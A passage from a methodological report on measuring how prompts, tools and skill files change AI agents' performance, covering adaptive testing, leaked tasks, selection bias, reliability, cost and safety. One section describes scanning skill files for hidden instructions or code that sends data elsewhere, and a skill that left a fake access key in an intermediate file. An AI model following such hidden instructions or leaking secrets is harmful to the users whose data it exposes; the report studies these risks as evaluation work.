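*Adaptive Measurement of Change in the Context of Item Parameter Drift* (2025) simulated a similar problem for people taking two adaptive tests. When the difficulty of some questions changed between tests, the estimated change in ability was too large, and it grew with the number of affected questions. The study recommends first confirming that the difficulties are stable. Scaffold evaluators can't require this, since a scaffold's whole purpose may be to make certain tasks easier. But they can fix the share of each kind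 of task in advance to match the intended use, and report the gain for each kind. Test designers call fixing these shares content balancing, and Han and Huh list it as one of the three components of task selection in *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tests whether a subset of tasks chosen with some scaffolds ranks agents on a new scaffold as the full suite does. The method keeps only tasks that earlier agents passed between 30% and 70% of the time. Across seven suites, this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. On the six suites that allowed the test, Ndzomga chose tasks without one scaffold's results, then ranked the agents that used that scaffold. These rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with those from the full suite.

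Predictions of the agents' actual scores were less reliable. With the best selection method for each suite, they explained 90% of the variance when Ndzomga held out one agent at a time, and 65% when Ndzomga held out all the agents with the same scaffold. Ndzomga attributes the decline to the change of scaffold. However, predictions for a random fifth of the agents, held out together, explained only 54%, so the new scaffold may not be the main cause.

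A subset that ranks agents stably may still fail to measure a scaffold's gain. Even the best methods put about 10% of pairs in the wrong order when the scaffold was new, and those were probably the pairs with the closest scores. The same model with and without a scaffold would often score that closely. The 30–70% range is also centred on the average earlier agent. A system three logits above that average would pass roughly 90% of even the hardest tasks in the range, so the evaluator should choose tasks based on the tested model's own ability.

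Choosing the hardest tasks gave the worst rankings in Ndzomga's comparison (a correlation of 0.64) because most agents failed nearly all of them. But for a model that already scores near the maximum, the hardest tasks may be the only informative ones in the suite.

### Leaked tasks and upkeep of the bank

A task becomes less useful once its solution is in a model's training data. If a leaked solution turns one failure into a pass in a 25-task adaptive test, the estimated ability rises by about 0.16 logits, and the test moves on to harder tasks than it should. With separate tests for the two conditions, a leaked task may appear in only one of them and create a false gain or loss. In a shared sequence, the model will usually pass the task both times. This wastes a pair of runs but favours neither condition, unless the scaffold gives access to the answer, for example through a search tool that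 finds the published repair.

Adaptive tests can make leaks more likely because they keep reusing the most informative tasks. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a common safeguard, exposure control, which limits how often any one task appears. To do this, ATLAS chooses at random among the five most informative questions after the first one. Li and colleagues report an exposure rate below 12% on every suite, but this must be an average, because every model starts with the same question. An evaluator testing a scaffold can also withhold part of the task bank from its developers, who might otherwise tune the scaffold to those tasks.

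Difficulty estimates also become outdated as models change. Li and colleagues estimated the parameters of the science suite ARC from models released before May 2024 and tested ATLAS on later ones. The average error in its ability estimates was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random, so the evaluator should re-estimate difficulties as results from new systems come in. If one task has become much easier while others of similar difficulty have not, it may have leaked.

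Ndzomga suggests running the full suite occasionally and keeping the chosen subset until the correlation between its rankings and the full rankings falls below 0.75. That threshold is too loose for measuring small gains, but the full runs are still useful, especially after a large jump in capability. Ndzomga also estimates that a new bank needs full results from about 5 to 10 agents before the subset is reliable enough to use, and from about 15 before it is stable. A team that plans to test only one scaffold may therefore spend more on building the bank than it saves by using the subset.

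## Making harder tasks without biasing the result

When a suite has too few hard tasks for the model under test, an evaluator can ask experts to write new ones, combine or alter old ones, keep only the tasks that models fail, or generate tasks from the skill file. All these methods can produce tasks that are hard for the wrong reasons. Keeping only failed tasks or generating tasks from the skill file can also make a useless scaffold look helpful.

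### Tasks written by experts

Bercovich (2026), in *Good Benchmarks*, describes how contributors to the command-line suite Terminal-Bench write good tasks:

1. The author starts from a problem they had to solve at work and states the required outcome briefly, without prescribing a method.
2. The author writes a program that checks the outcome and accepts any valid way of reaching it.
3. The author supplies a solution that uses only the information the agent will have. If the task is to diagnose a fault, the solution has to investigate before it repairs anything.
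4. Agents attempt the task several times. The author and a reviewer who could solve the task themselves then read the failed attempts.

Some tasks took months and well over 40 hours of work to make. At 40 hours each, 100 tasks would take one person about two years. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) gives a similar example from mathematics, where researchers reportedly spent months writing a few hundred problems for the FrontierMath suite. Repairing existing tasks takes much less time. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues had 23 engineers review 200 suspect tasks in 404 hours, or about two hours per task.

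Tasks written by experts aren't necessarily difficult for models. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) began with 599 candidate tasks but kept only the hardest groups, because leading models scored so high on the full set.

Task authors can also create false difficulty. Bercovich reports that many start with an instruction that works and delete words until the model fails. The task is then hard only because a fact is missing, and a skill file that happens to contain it will produce a large lift. The evaluator can detect this by putting the fact back into the instruction and checking whether the task becomes very easy.

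The evaluator can check the grading in a similar way, by temporarily telling the agent which method to use and adding hints. If the agent still fails, the checking program may be rejecting correct work. Such errors are common even in well-known suites. Experts who regraded six physics suites for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found flaws in all six that made leading models look substantially weaker than they were.

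### Combining existing tasks

Fang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CodeWalk*, build hard coding tasks out of easier ones without using a language model. For tasks with several bugs, their program works as follows:

1. It collects bugs from one code repository, each with a known repair and tests that fail until someone makes the repair.
2. It picks one bug at random, then adds others whose repairs change a file in common with a bug already picked.
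3. It goes back to the version of the code from before the earliest repair, where all the bugs should be present, and adds all the tests.
4. It keeps the task only if every bug's tests fail at the start and all of them pass once it applies the known repairs together.

The first condition in step 4 removes tasks that are easier than they look, and the second shows that the task is solvable and that the grading accepts a correct solution. Fang and colleagues also chain functions so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. The model must then prove the whole chain correct or judge whether two chains are equivalent. They made more than 1,700 tasks in four domains, and no domain took more than about four hours of computing.

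These are the pass rates by number of combined parts:

| Task | Model | 1 part | 2 parts | 3 parts | 10 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repair | GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 86.5% | 78.6% | – |
| Bug repair | Kimi K3 | 82.0% | 61.5% | 43.5% | – |
| Proofs | GPT-5.6-Sol | 94.0% | 69.0% | 35.0% | 0% |
| Proofs | Kimi K3 | 87.9% | 69.6% | 57.9% | 0% |
| Equivalence | GPT-5.6-Sol | 98.8% | 90.2% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
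| Equivalence | Kimi K3 | 95.3% | 87.8% | 90.5% | 73.3% |

If a model passes each part with probability *p*, and the parts are independent, it passes *N* of them together with probability *pᴺ*. For GPT-5.6-Sol, this predicts 0.94³ ≈ 83% on three chained proofs, far above the 35% observed. Combining the parts must therefore add difficulty. In bug repair, the agent has to find an unknown number of bugs from one list of failing tests, and one repair can interfere with another.

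Fang and colleagues count a failure on combined bugs as interference whenever the model solved each bug alone. GPT-5.6-Sol solved every bug alone, so by definition interference accounts for 100% of its failures among the tasks where they could check. That figure can't show whether the model struggled to find the causes or to reconcile the repairs.

Combining tasks strengthens the evidence about a scaffold only if it creates new difficulty that the scaffold can reduce. Suppose the model passes 95% of single tasks, a scaffold halves its failures, and the parts of a combined task pass or fail independently. On 300 single tasks, the lift is 2.5 points. If the evaluator joins them into 100 tasks of three parts each, the pass rate rises from 85.7% to 92.7%, a lift of 7 points. But there are only a third as many results, and the lift is about 1.6 standard errors in both cases if the runs with and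 without the scaffold are independent. A scaffold that keeps a list of open bugs might reduce the difficulty created by combining tasks, while a skill file about one software library probably wouldn't.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* warns that making tasks longer often increases ambiguity faster than real difficulty. The equivalence tasks have a different weakness, because with ten parts the two strong models recognised only about half of the equivalent programs but caught nearly all of the programs that differed. A scaffold could raise the score just by making the model answer "equivalent" more often, so the evaluator should report errors on equivalent programs separately from errors on differing ones.

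### Altering old tasks

In *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns a mathematics problem into a template, a generator that picks values for it, and a program that computes the answer. The problem "Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob" can then be reused with any valid numbers. To make a harder version, the model changes the calculation, for example by having Alice buy more apples afterwards.

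If a change keeps the calculation the same, the program must reproduce the original problem's known answer. A harder version has no known answer, so a judge model sees five proposed answers in random order, two from the program and three deliberately altered. The judge must classify at least four correctly. Experts then solve the new problems without seeing the code and compare answers. They accepted all 220 of the same-calculation problems they checked, but only 75.4% of the harder versions. Repairs raised the usable share to 95.1%.

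Writing the programs cost about $100 for 1,319 school problems and about $11 per problem for AIME, an American mathematics competition. These figures exclude the experts' time. An evaluator who skipped the experts' audit would have kept many flawed problems.

Changing only the numbers in the problems lowered the average score of 16 models on AIME 2024 from 84.5% to 70.3%. The same change made almost no difference on Beyond-AIME, a set of equally hard but less widely used problems. Familiarity with published problems therefore seems to have inflated the original AIME scores, and an evaluator may recover some headroom just by changing the numbers.

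Changing the calculation lowered scores further. On 14 problems from one of the 2024 papers, the models averaged 84.9% on the originals, 68.7% on harder versions, and 58.6% when the judge picked the hardest of up to five versions. The sample is small, and the models date from 2025, so newer models may score higher on the same versions.

The same procedure made the hardest suite easier. On AMO-Bench, a set of olympiad problems, the average score rose from 31.8% to 44.6%. Cheng and colleagues suggest three reasons. A program has to be able to compute the answer, which favours problems that can be solved by trying every case. The judge also tends to reject the hardest problems, because it can't distinguish right answers to them from wrong ones. Finally, the AMO-Bench problems were selected because they challenged strong models, and newly generated problems tend to be closer to ordinary difficulty.

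### Keeping the tasks that models fail

Filtering a large pool of tasks for those that models fail requires no new writing, and the evaluator may already have the necessary runs. *ActuBench* (2026), for example, used language models to generate 200 multiple-choice questions on actuarial work and kept the 100 that the evaluated models answered worst.

Selecting tasks that the model fails collects faulty tasks along with hard ones. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 tasks are impossible and the model passes each of the others 90% of the time. It fails about 118 tasks in one run, and 17% of those are impossible. If the evaluator keeps only tasks that the model fails three times in a row, about 21 remain, and 20 of them are impossible. A stricter filter therefore makes it more important to check the reference solution and read the failed attempts.

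Keeping only the tasks that the base model failed also selects tasks it failed by chance. If the model has a 90% chance of passing each of 1,000 tasks, it will fail about 100 of them in one run. On a rerun of those 100 with no scaffold, it will pass about 90. An evaluator who reran them with a scaffold that has no effect, and compared the result with the earlier score of zero, would report a lift of about 90 points.

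The size of this selection error depends on how chance is spread over the tasks:

| Suite of 1,000 tasks | Failures in the first run | Passes when those tasks are rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Each task passes 90% of the time | 100 | 90 |
| 800 tasks pass 99% of the time and 200 pass 54% | 100 | 58 |
| 900 tasks always pass and 100 never do | 100 | 0 |

All three suites have a baseline of 90%, so we can't tell from the score alone how large the error will be. Chance often plays a large part. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) reports four runs of GPT-5.1 on 200 questions about a chemistry simulator. The model got 118 questions right in some runs and wrong in others, and only 40 wrong every time. Results can be just as unstable near the ceiling. When Dan and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses, differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in passes and failures, and 65% was not explained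 by the task, the model or the harness.

Requiring two failures instead of one doesn't solve the problem. In the table's second suite, about 42 tasks fail twice in a row, and they still pass 54% of the time on the next attempt.

The remedy is to keep the runs that select the tasks out of the comparison:

1. Run the bare model, or another model, on the whole pool and choose the tasks.
2. Check the chosen tasks for faults and fix the list.
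3. Run the model with and without the scaffold on that list, and compare only these new runs.

If the scaffold were useless, both conditions in the second suite would then pass about 58 of the 100 tasks, and the lift would be close to zero.

*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a study of what changes when a developer switches models, applies this rule to choosing whole suites. The researchers drew 30 random questions from each of 11 suites and ran three models ten times on each question. In each of three categories, they chose the suite with the largest share of questions that at least one model answered correctly between 10% and 90% of the time, and required that share to be at least 35%. They excluded these runs from the main analysis.

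A different model can also select the tasks, so that the tested model's bad luck doesn't affect which ones are chosen. But tasks that are hard for one model may be easy for another. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, started with 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the four options without the question, in eight random orders, and removed the questions it answered correctly five or more times. On the remaining 8,128, still without seeing the question, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. Ovcharov was selecting for questions that a model can't guess, not for difficulty in general, but the same risk applies to any filter. An evaluator who selects tasks with a weaker model should therefore confirm that the tested model still has headroom on them.

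Using some of the evaluated models to select questions also distorts comparisons between models. *ActuBench* includes the low scores that put a question in the set in those models' results. A model added later would have a slight advantage because its own chance errors didn't affect which questions were selected.

The lift on selected tasks can differ from the lift on the whole pool, even when it is measured without bias. If a scaffold adds 20 points on 100 selected tasks and nothing on the other 900, its lift over the pool is 2 points. The evaluator should state which figure they are reporting, and test a random sample of the unselected tasks before assuming that the scaffold has no effect on them.

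### SkillAudit's gains by baseline score

Selection error can also arise when an evaluator groups tasks after the test. The SkillAudit study, *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment*, sorted 643 scenarios for GPT-5.4 in Codex by the agent's score without the skill. The gain was very large where that score was low and almost zero where it was high. But each scenario had only one run without the skill, and the score from that run both determined the scenario's group and served as the baseline for its gain.

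An invented example shows what this can do. Suppose a skill has no effect, each scenario has five checks, and the agent passes each check 76% of the time, independently, with or without the skill:

| Score without the skill | SkillAudit's scenarios | SkillAudit's average gain | Average gain from a useless skill in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 93 | 0.648 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 166 | 0.269 | 0.04 |
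| Above 0.8 | 384 | 0.034 | −0.24 |

In the example, all the scenarios are equally difficult and the skill does nothing. A scenario enters the lowest group only because the agent had an unlucky run, and its next run averages 0.76. The highest group contains the lucky runs, so its scores fall. Together, these changes produce a steep gradient across the groups.

SkillAudit's scenarios surely differ in difficulty, and many of its skills probably help. The gradient would exist even without random variation in the scores, because a scenario that already scores above 0.8 can gain less than 0.2. But 0.648 is probably too high for the gain in scenarios where the agent usually does badly, and 0.034 is probably too low for those where it usually does well. One run per condition is too few to estimate the size of these errors. The average gain over all 643 scenarios is free of this problem, because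 grouping only changes which row each gain is counted in.

A second run without the skill would fix the problem, because one run could be used to group the scenarios and the other as the baseline. The study's existing data could also fix it without new runs. Five other configurations attempted the same scenarios without the skills, so their scores could be used to group the scenarios, and the GPT-5.4 runs in Codex could be used to measure the gain.

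### Writing tasks from the skill file

Few existing suites cover the narrow job that a typical skill does, so evaluators often generate tasks from the skill itself. Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, describe a pipeline that made about 1,000 tasks from 500 public skills:

1. One agent reads the skill and works out which tools, accounts and files the tasks will need.
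2. A second agent proposes realistic requests, finds or creates the input files, and writes two hidden scoring lists. One covers whether the work achieves its goal and the other whether it follows the skill's instructions.
3. A third agent discards tasks that can't run, and tasks whose text gives away the solution steps or the scoring list.

The pipeline can run without people, so each new task requires little more than model calls. But the tasks stayed too easy. Nearly all the models achieved the goals on most tasks without the skills, which left little room for a gain in completed work. Shaposhnikov and colleagues suggest that calibrating the difficulty needed more computing, and that a fully synthetic process may not produce tasks hard enough to challenge the best models without human feedback. SkillAudit had a similar problem, since the bare agent often passed every check.

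Automatic generation with a difficulty filter can produce hard questions, but they may be less valid. *DRBENCHER* (2026) generates questions that require an agent to identify something, look up its properties and do a calculation. The best model scored 20%, but human reviewers judged 76% of the questions valid, so part of the apparent headroom is unattainable.

Tasks made from a skill can bias the comparison for or against the skill. If the task text reveals the skill's procedure, the bare model gets the same help and the lift shrinks. SkillAudit therefore shows the agent only the business goal and gives its analysis of the skill only to the grader.

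Leaks can remain despite such precautions. One of Shaposhnikov and colleagues' examples is a skill for updating scripts that use an old command-line program from the AI company Hugging Face. The skill requires scripts to log in through a setting called HF_TOKEN, and a scoring item worth 10 points checks for it. But the task text also includes an instruction to use HF_TOKEN, so the skill can add little on that item.

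The opposite error is to score the agent on preferences that only the skill reveals. In the same example, the agent without the skill kept using the old program name, huggingface-cli, instead of the new one, hf. It lost 30 points across four scoring items for that one mistake. Shaposhnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison favours the skill "by construction".

Some of a skill's lift may come from scoring items that express only the skill's preferences. To see how much, an evaluator can ask someone who hasn't read the skill to separate these items from those the task states and those a working result needs. The evaluator should then report the lift for each kind. A firm that wrote a skill to enforce its house style will care most about the preferences, while someone choosing a public skill may not care about them at all.

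In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han and colleagues used a language model to write ten requirements per skill for a real code repository, each exercising a different part of the skill's stated scope. The agent sees the acceptance criteria, and a second prompt turns each criterion into tests that run the finished code. This checks the scope more evenly than three scenarios can, but showing the criteria may also reveal steps that the bare agent would have forgotten.

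Han and colleagues note that their tests may still favour particular implementations. One skill explains how to use Viper, a library for loading program settings, and its requirements call for the agent to use that library. All 40 runs with the skill used it, compared with 20 of the 40 without. Many of the agents that wrote their own loaders failed the tests, for instance because their settings overrode each other in the wrong order, which is a real defect. But a test that depended on the library itself would also reject a correct loader written without it. An evaluator could check for this by writing a correct solution without the library and running the tests on it.

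### Hard tasks inside and outside the scaffold's scope

A task can be hard in a way that the scaffold doesn't address. A tax return might be difficult because the PDF form has unlabelled fields or because the tax rules are complicated, and a skill for filling in forms can help only with the fields. If most of the hard tasks are hard for reasons the skill doesn't address, a useful skill will show no lift even when the base model scores well below the maximum.

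Bercovich recommends checking whether agents fail at the part of a task that its author said was hard. An evaluator can use the same check for a scaffold by reading the bare model's failed attempts and recording the cause of each before anyone has seen results with the scaffold. The share of failures whose cause the scaffold could plausibly remove is a rough upper limit on the share it will prevent.

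The test should also include hard tasks outside the scaffold's scope, as controls. These also need room for improvement, and preferably a baseline close to that of the in-scope tasks. Suppose both groups start at 60%, and a form-filling skill raises the form tasks to 80% and the controls to 66%. The skill adds 14 points more on the form tasks than on the controls. The 6-point gain on the controls may be chance, or it may come from general advice in the skill, such as to check the finished work, which a single sentence in the prompt could replace.

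Some controls should be close to the edge of the skill's scope, where the agent might load the skill by mistake or follow it too literally. In one case from Han and colleagues, the agent copied a file location from the skill's template even though the task specified a different one.

Neither group shows how often the skill will be useful. Han and colleagues point out that requirements written from a skill don't follow the natural distribution of engineering requests. To estimate how often the skill will help, the evaluator needs a sample of real requests, such as past prompts, bug reports or support tickets, sorted by scope before the test. If 5% of an office's requests involve forms, a 20-point lift on forms and none elsewhere would raise its overall success rate by 1 point. The forms in that sample may also be much easier than the ones an evaluator chose to create headroom, so the gain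 could be even smaller.

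## Measuring reliability, conduct and cost when nearly every task is solved

Harder tasks take a lot of work to make and may have little in common with what users ask for. An evaluator can also keep the existing tasks and measure how reliably and how well the model does them. A model that passes nearly every task may still fail one run in fifty, leave a password in a temporary file, take longer than necessary or ignore a firm's conventions. A scaffold could reduce any of these problems even if the pass rate can barely rise.

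### Success on every repeat

The repeat score is the share of tasks that a system passes on every one of *k* runs. It matters for work such as a report that an agent produces every night without supervision. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, the repeat score is *pᵏ*. A pass rate of 98% gives 0.98⁸ ≈ 85% over eight runs, and 99.5% gives 0.995⁸ ≈ 96%. A scaffold that raises the pass rate from 98% to 99.5% therefore raises the eight-run repeat score by about 11 points.

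This calculation assumes that every task has the same pass rate. In practice, failures often cluster on a few tasks, and the repeat score is then the average of each task's own *pᵏ*. In all three rows below, the scaffold raises the average pass rate from 98% to 99.5%:

| Where the failures occur | Repeat score without the scaffold | Repeat score with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often on every task | 85.1% | 96.1% | 11.0 points |
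| Only on one task in ten, which passes 80% of the time without the scaffold and 95% with it | 91.7% | 96.6% | 5.0 points |
| Only on tasks that fail every time | 98.0% | 99.5% | 1.5 points |

An evaluator therefore can't work out the repeat score from the average pass rate. They have to run each task several times and keep the results separate.

Clustering matters only when the same task is repeated. A user who gives the bare model eight different tasks, drawn at random, has an 85% chance of eight successes in all three rows. A job with many steps can be more like a series of different tasks than one task repeated. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, notes that small error rates can compound until most such jobs fail. If the steps are independent, most jobs fail at 17 steps when each step has a 96% success rate, and at 35 steps when each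 has a 98% rate.

Raising a task's observed pass rate to the power *k* overestimates its repeat score on average. If nine of a task's ten runs pass, the better estimate for eight runs is the share of all possible groups of eight from those ten that contain no failure. That share is C(9, 8)/C(10, 8) = 9/45, or 20%, whereas 0.9⁸ is 43%. The estimate for a single task is very rough, but the errors tend to cancel over many tasks.

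With eight runs per condition on each of 100 tasks that all fail equally often, the 1.5-point gain and the 11-point gain are both about 2.7 standard errors from zero, so the larger gain is not stronger evidence that the scaffold works. A repeat score is still worth reporting because users need the system to succeed every time.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how consistently 18 models correctly answer 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

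The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. All five solved every family when one success in four attempts was enough, so they were evidently able to answer the questions, but not every time.

*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports individual scores. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the stricter measure, so a scaffold could add at most 2.2 points to the first score and 7.6 to the second. If the 16 answers were independent and equally likely to be right, Astra would have scored only 0.978¹⁶ ≈ 70% on the stricter measure. Its failures must therefore cluster in certain families, and an estimate based on the pass rate alone would have greatly understated its reliability.

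These scores don't show how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately looked for questions that models get wrong. An original question qualified only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at the original questions.

The study also didn't test any scaffolds, since the models had no system prompt, web search or code. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with text, so a prompt that tells the model to think longer would probably leave most of the failures in place. A tool that enlarges part of a picture might fix more of them.

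### Safety of the steps taken

A correct final result can hide an unsafe step. Kevin and colleagues tested a public skill for removing sensitive details from agent transcripts, using a transcript that contained a fake access key. The agent got full marks for accuracy both with and without the skill. But the skill's script left the key in an intermediate file, and the agent cleaned only the final one. Without the skill, no such copy remained. A check of only the final file would have missed this fault. The comparison used a single pair of runs, so it doesn't show how common the fault is.

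To catch such faults, an evaluator has to check the commands the agent ran and all the files it left behind. If the bare model never leaks a secret, a scaffold can only match or worsen that record. The rule of three also applies, so 100 runs without a leak are still compatible with a leak rate of up to 3%.

*From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* checks safety in two stages. A language model first looks for 21 kinds of risk in the skill's files, such as hidden instructions or code that sends data elsewhere. An agent then does a task designed to trigger each risk found. The tests confirmed 23% of the risks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, 37% with GPT-5.1 in Codex and 53% with GPT-5.4 in Codex. A skill that is safe with one model may therefore be unsafe with another. Lift was also a poor guide to safety (correlation 0.11).

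SkillAudit, the system used in that study, starts each skill at 100 points, subtracts a penalty for each risk and classifies it as risky if it scores below 80. By this standard, 17 of the 226 skills (7.5%) were risky. But the largest penalty for one risk is 15 points, so a skill with a single severe flaw would still score 85, even if the agent demonstrably triggers that flaw. An evaluator should report every confirmed severe flaw separately, because a leaked password can do serious harm even if every other file is harmless.

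### Time, tokens and money

A scaffold can still change cost and completion time when the pass rate is already 100%. Even if a model passes every task with and without the scaffold, the scaffold could halve or double the time it takes.

*From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* reports that skills increased GPT-5.4's running time in Codex by 13% and its input by 24%. Both figures are averages of the relative change in each pair of runs, and the input figure excludes text the provider had already cached. The totals rose much less. With a skill, the average run took 165 seconds instead of 157, an increase of 5%, and used about 43,000 tokens instead of 40,000, an increase of roughly 8%.

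Averaging the relative changes across tasks exaggerates the overhead a scaffold adds. Suppose one task takes 100 seconds without the skill and 200 with it, while another takes 200 without and 100 with. The total is 300 seconds either way, but the changes are +100% and −50%, which average to a 25% increase. SkillAudit caps each increase at 100%, but that wouldn't change this result, so chance variation could still make a skill with no effect appear to add overhead. A firm pays for the total, so an evaluator should divide the total time or cost with the scaffold by the total without it.

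SkillAudit also leaves out pairs in which either run passed none of the checks, so it doesn't count the extra time when a skill turns a quick, complete failure into a slow success. Including every run is safer.

Skills also raised the average cost per task in 17 of the 19 configurations that Shaposhnikov and colleagues tested. With Claude Opus 4.7, it rose from $2.56 to $3.94, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell from $0.87 to $0.70.

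When the baseline is high, a scaffold that adds little to the cost of each task can still cost a lot per failure prevented. Suppose a scaffold adds $0.20 to a task and halves the failures. Over 1,000 tasks it costs an extra $200. At a 50% baseline it prevents 250 failures, or one for every $0.80. At a 95% baseline it prevents only 25, or one for every $8.

A scaffold can also save money by letting a cheaper model do the work. In the same study, GPT-5.4 nano with skills scored 93.4 out of 100 for achieving the tasks' goals, at $0.08 per task, while Opus 4.8 without skills scored 93.3, at $2.66. An evaluator who tested only Opus 4.8 would have seen that adding skills brought a small gain at a higher cost, and would have missed the option of switching models. These are averages over many kinds of work, so a firm would have to repeat the comparison on its own tasks.

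### Following the skill's instructions

Shaposhnikov and colleagues give the clearest example of an outcome with plenty of room when correctness has little. Each of their roughly 1,000 tasks had one score out of 100 for achieving the goal and another for following the skill's instructions. These are six of the 19 configurations. The last two columns are recalculated from the published scores:

| Model | Goals, without → with skills | Instructions, without → with skills | Headroom closed, goals | Headroom closed, instructions |
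|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.3 → 97.5 | 59.8 → 88.0 | 63% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.8 → 97.0 | 49.0 → 85.9 | 71% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 → 96.5 | 56.5 → 79.9 | 56% | 54% |
| GLM 5.1 | 90.3 → 97.2 | 51.2 → 85.0 | 71% | 69% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 89.3 → 92.0 | 48.7 → 60.1 | 25% | 22% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 66.0 → 66.0 | 30.4 → 46.8 | 0% | 24% |

With skills, Opus 4.8 gained 4.2 points on goals and 28.2 on instructions, but the skills closed a similar share of the headroom on both scores. The two shares were within 9 percentage points of each other in 18 of the 19 configurations. The gain on instructions is larger in points mostly because the baseline is lower, since the agent without the skill never saw the instructions. The difference in points is therefore not good evidence that skills mainly change how the agent works and hardly affect whether it succeeds.

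The gains were largest where skills set out an exact procedure. In media and file processing, the average score for following instructions rose from 32 to 70. In testing and code quality, where skills mostly give general advice, it rose from 52 to 69.

The exact figures warrant caution for two reasons. The researchers work at Tessl, which runs a public registry of skills and so has a commercial interest in showing that skills are useful, and they found the study's skills through that registry. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also received the agent's logs, which could reveal whether the agent had used a skill.

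### Outcome and process scores in ACES

ACES, the NVIDIA system, uses six measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Kevin and colleagues report these average lifts over 947 pairs of runs, except that the security figure is worked out from the others:

| Measure | What it checks | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| Skill execution | Whether the agent opened the right skill, ran its script, read before acting and recovered from errors | 0.326 |
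| Behaviour check | How many of the behaviours listed by the skill's author appear in the log | 0.298 |
| Skill efficiency | Whether the agent avoided irrelevant skills and wasted tool calls | 0.276 |
| Goal accuracy | Whether the run achieved the user's goal | 0.217 |
| Accuracy | Whether the final response agrees with a reference answer and addresses the task | 0.143 |
| Security | Whether the log is free of unsafe actions | about 0.02 |

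The composite lift, averaged over all six measures, is 0.213 (95% interval 0.197 to 0.230). About 70% of it comes from the top three measures, which concern how the agent worked. An agent can't open a skill that the evaluator has withheld, so the baseline necessarily loses points on skill execution. Suppose a useless skill adds passes on only two of the four checks in that measure, because the agent opens the file and does so before acting. Skill execution then rises by 0.5 and the composite by about 0.08, although the user gains nothing.

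Kevin and colleagues recognise this problem and also report an outcome-only lift of 0.180, the average of the lifts in goal accuracy and accuracy. The problem still partly affects this figure, because accuracy depends on five yes-or-no questions, one of which is whether the agent identified the correct skill. That question alone could raise accuracy by as much as 0.2, more than its whole lift. Goal accuracy is the better guide to what users gained. In a slightly smaller set of runs that the researchers could reconstruct, its lift falls only from 0.218 to 0.190 if results missing from runs with the skill count as failures.

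A higher baseline already reduced the lift with GPT-5.5 in Codex. But the composite lift could stay above zero long after a model stops needing the skill, because a model tested without the skill gets no credit for opening the withheld file, however good it is. An evaluator should therefore use the outcome measures to decide whether a new model still needs the skill.

### When the scoring rules come from the scaffold

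A rubric taken from a skill can reward an agent for following useless rules. If a skill required the agent to name every output file after a planet, the instruction-following score would rise sharply, because an agent without the skill would have no reason to choose such names. In principle, rules like this could account for most of Opus 4.8's 28-point gain.

Such a rubric makes a gain likely but doesn't determine its size. GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 had similar baselines for following instructions, but GLM gained 34 points and Kimi only 11. That difference is useful to a firm that wrote a skill to enforce its own rules and needs a model that will follow them. Shaposhnikov and colleagues argue that for strong models, how the agent does a task now matters more than whether it can. Skills also raised the scores for achieving goals in 18 of the 19 configurations, so they do more than make models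 follow the skills' own rules.

The reply doesn't help someone choosing a public skill, who may not share its author's preferences. The goal scores are also only partly independent evidence, because both rubrics come from the skill.

A better safeguard is to choose, before any runs, outcomes that a user would want without knowing that the scaffold exists. An evaluator could do this as follows:

1. Give typical requests to someone who does this work but hasn't seen the scaffold, and ask what they would check in the result.
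2. Add any rules that the user's organisation already has, and state them in the request in both conditions.
3. Choose one main outcome, such as success on all of five runs, and set limits for the others, such as no leaked secrets and at most 10% more cost.
4. Record whether the agent opened the scaffold and followed its steps, but use this only to explain the result.

Step 2 changes what the test measures. If both agents know the firm's rules, the lift shows whether the skill works better than stating the rules. It might when there are many rules, because the skill can supply each one when the agent needs it.

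Testing many outcomes makes a false positive more likely, just as testing many scaffolds does. The evaluator should therefore choose the main outcome in advance or, if several matter equally, apply Holm's correction.

The skill for updating Hugging Face scripts shows how the rule works. Its rubric took points off for each old command name left in the script. A user who had never heard of the skill would want the script to run, since the task describes it as broken. Running the repaired script in a test environment would measure that directly. If the old commands fail, the bare agent fails the test for a reason the user cares about, and if they still work, it loses no points for using them.

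## Why studies of prompts, tools and skill files reach different results

In 2026, two large studies compared agents with and without skill files. SkillsBench, by Li and colleagues, found an average gain of 16.6 percentage points, while SWE-Skills-Bench, by Han and colleagues, found 0.3. Both results can be right because the studies used different skills, tasks and scoring rules.

### Two studies of skill files

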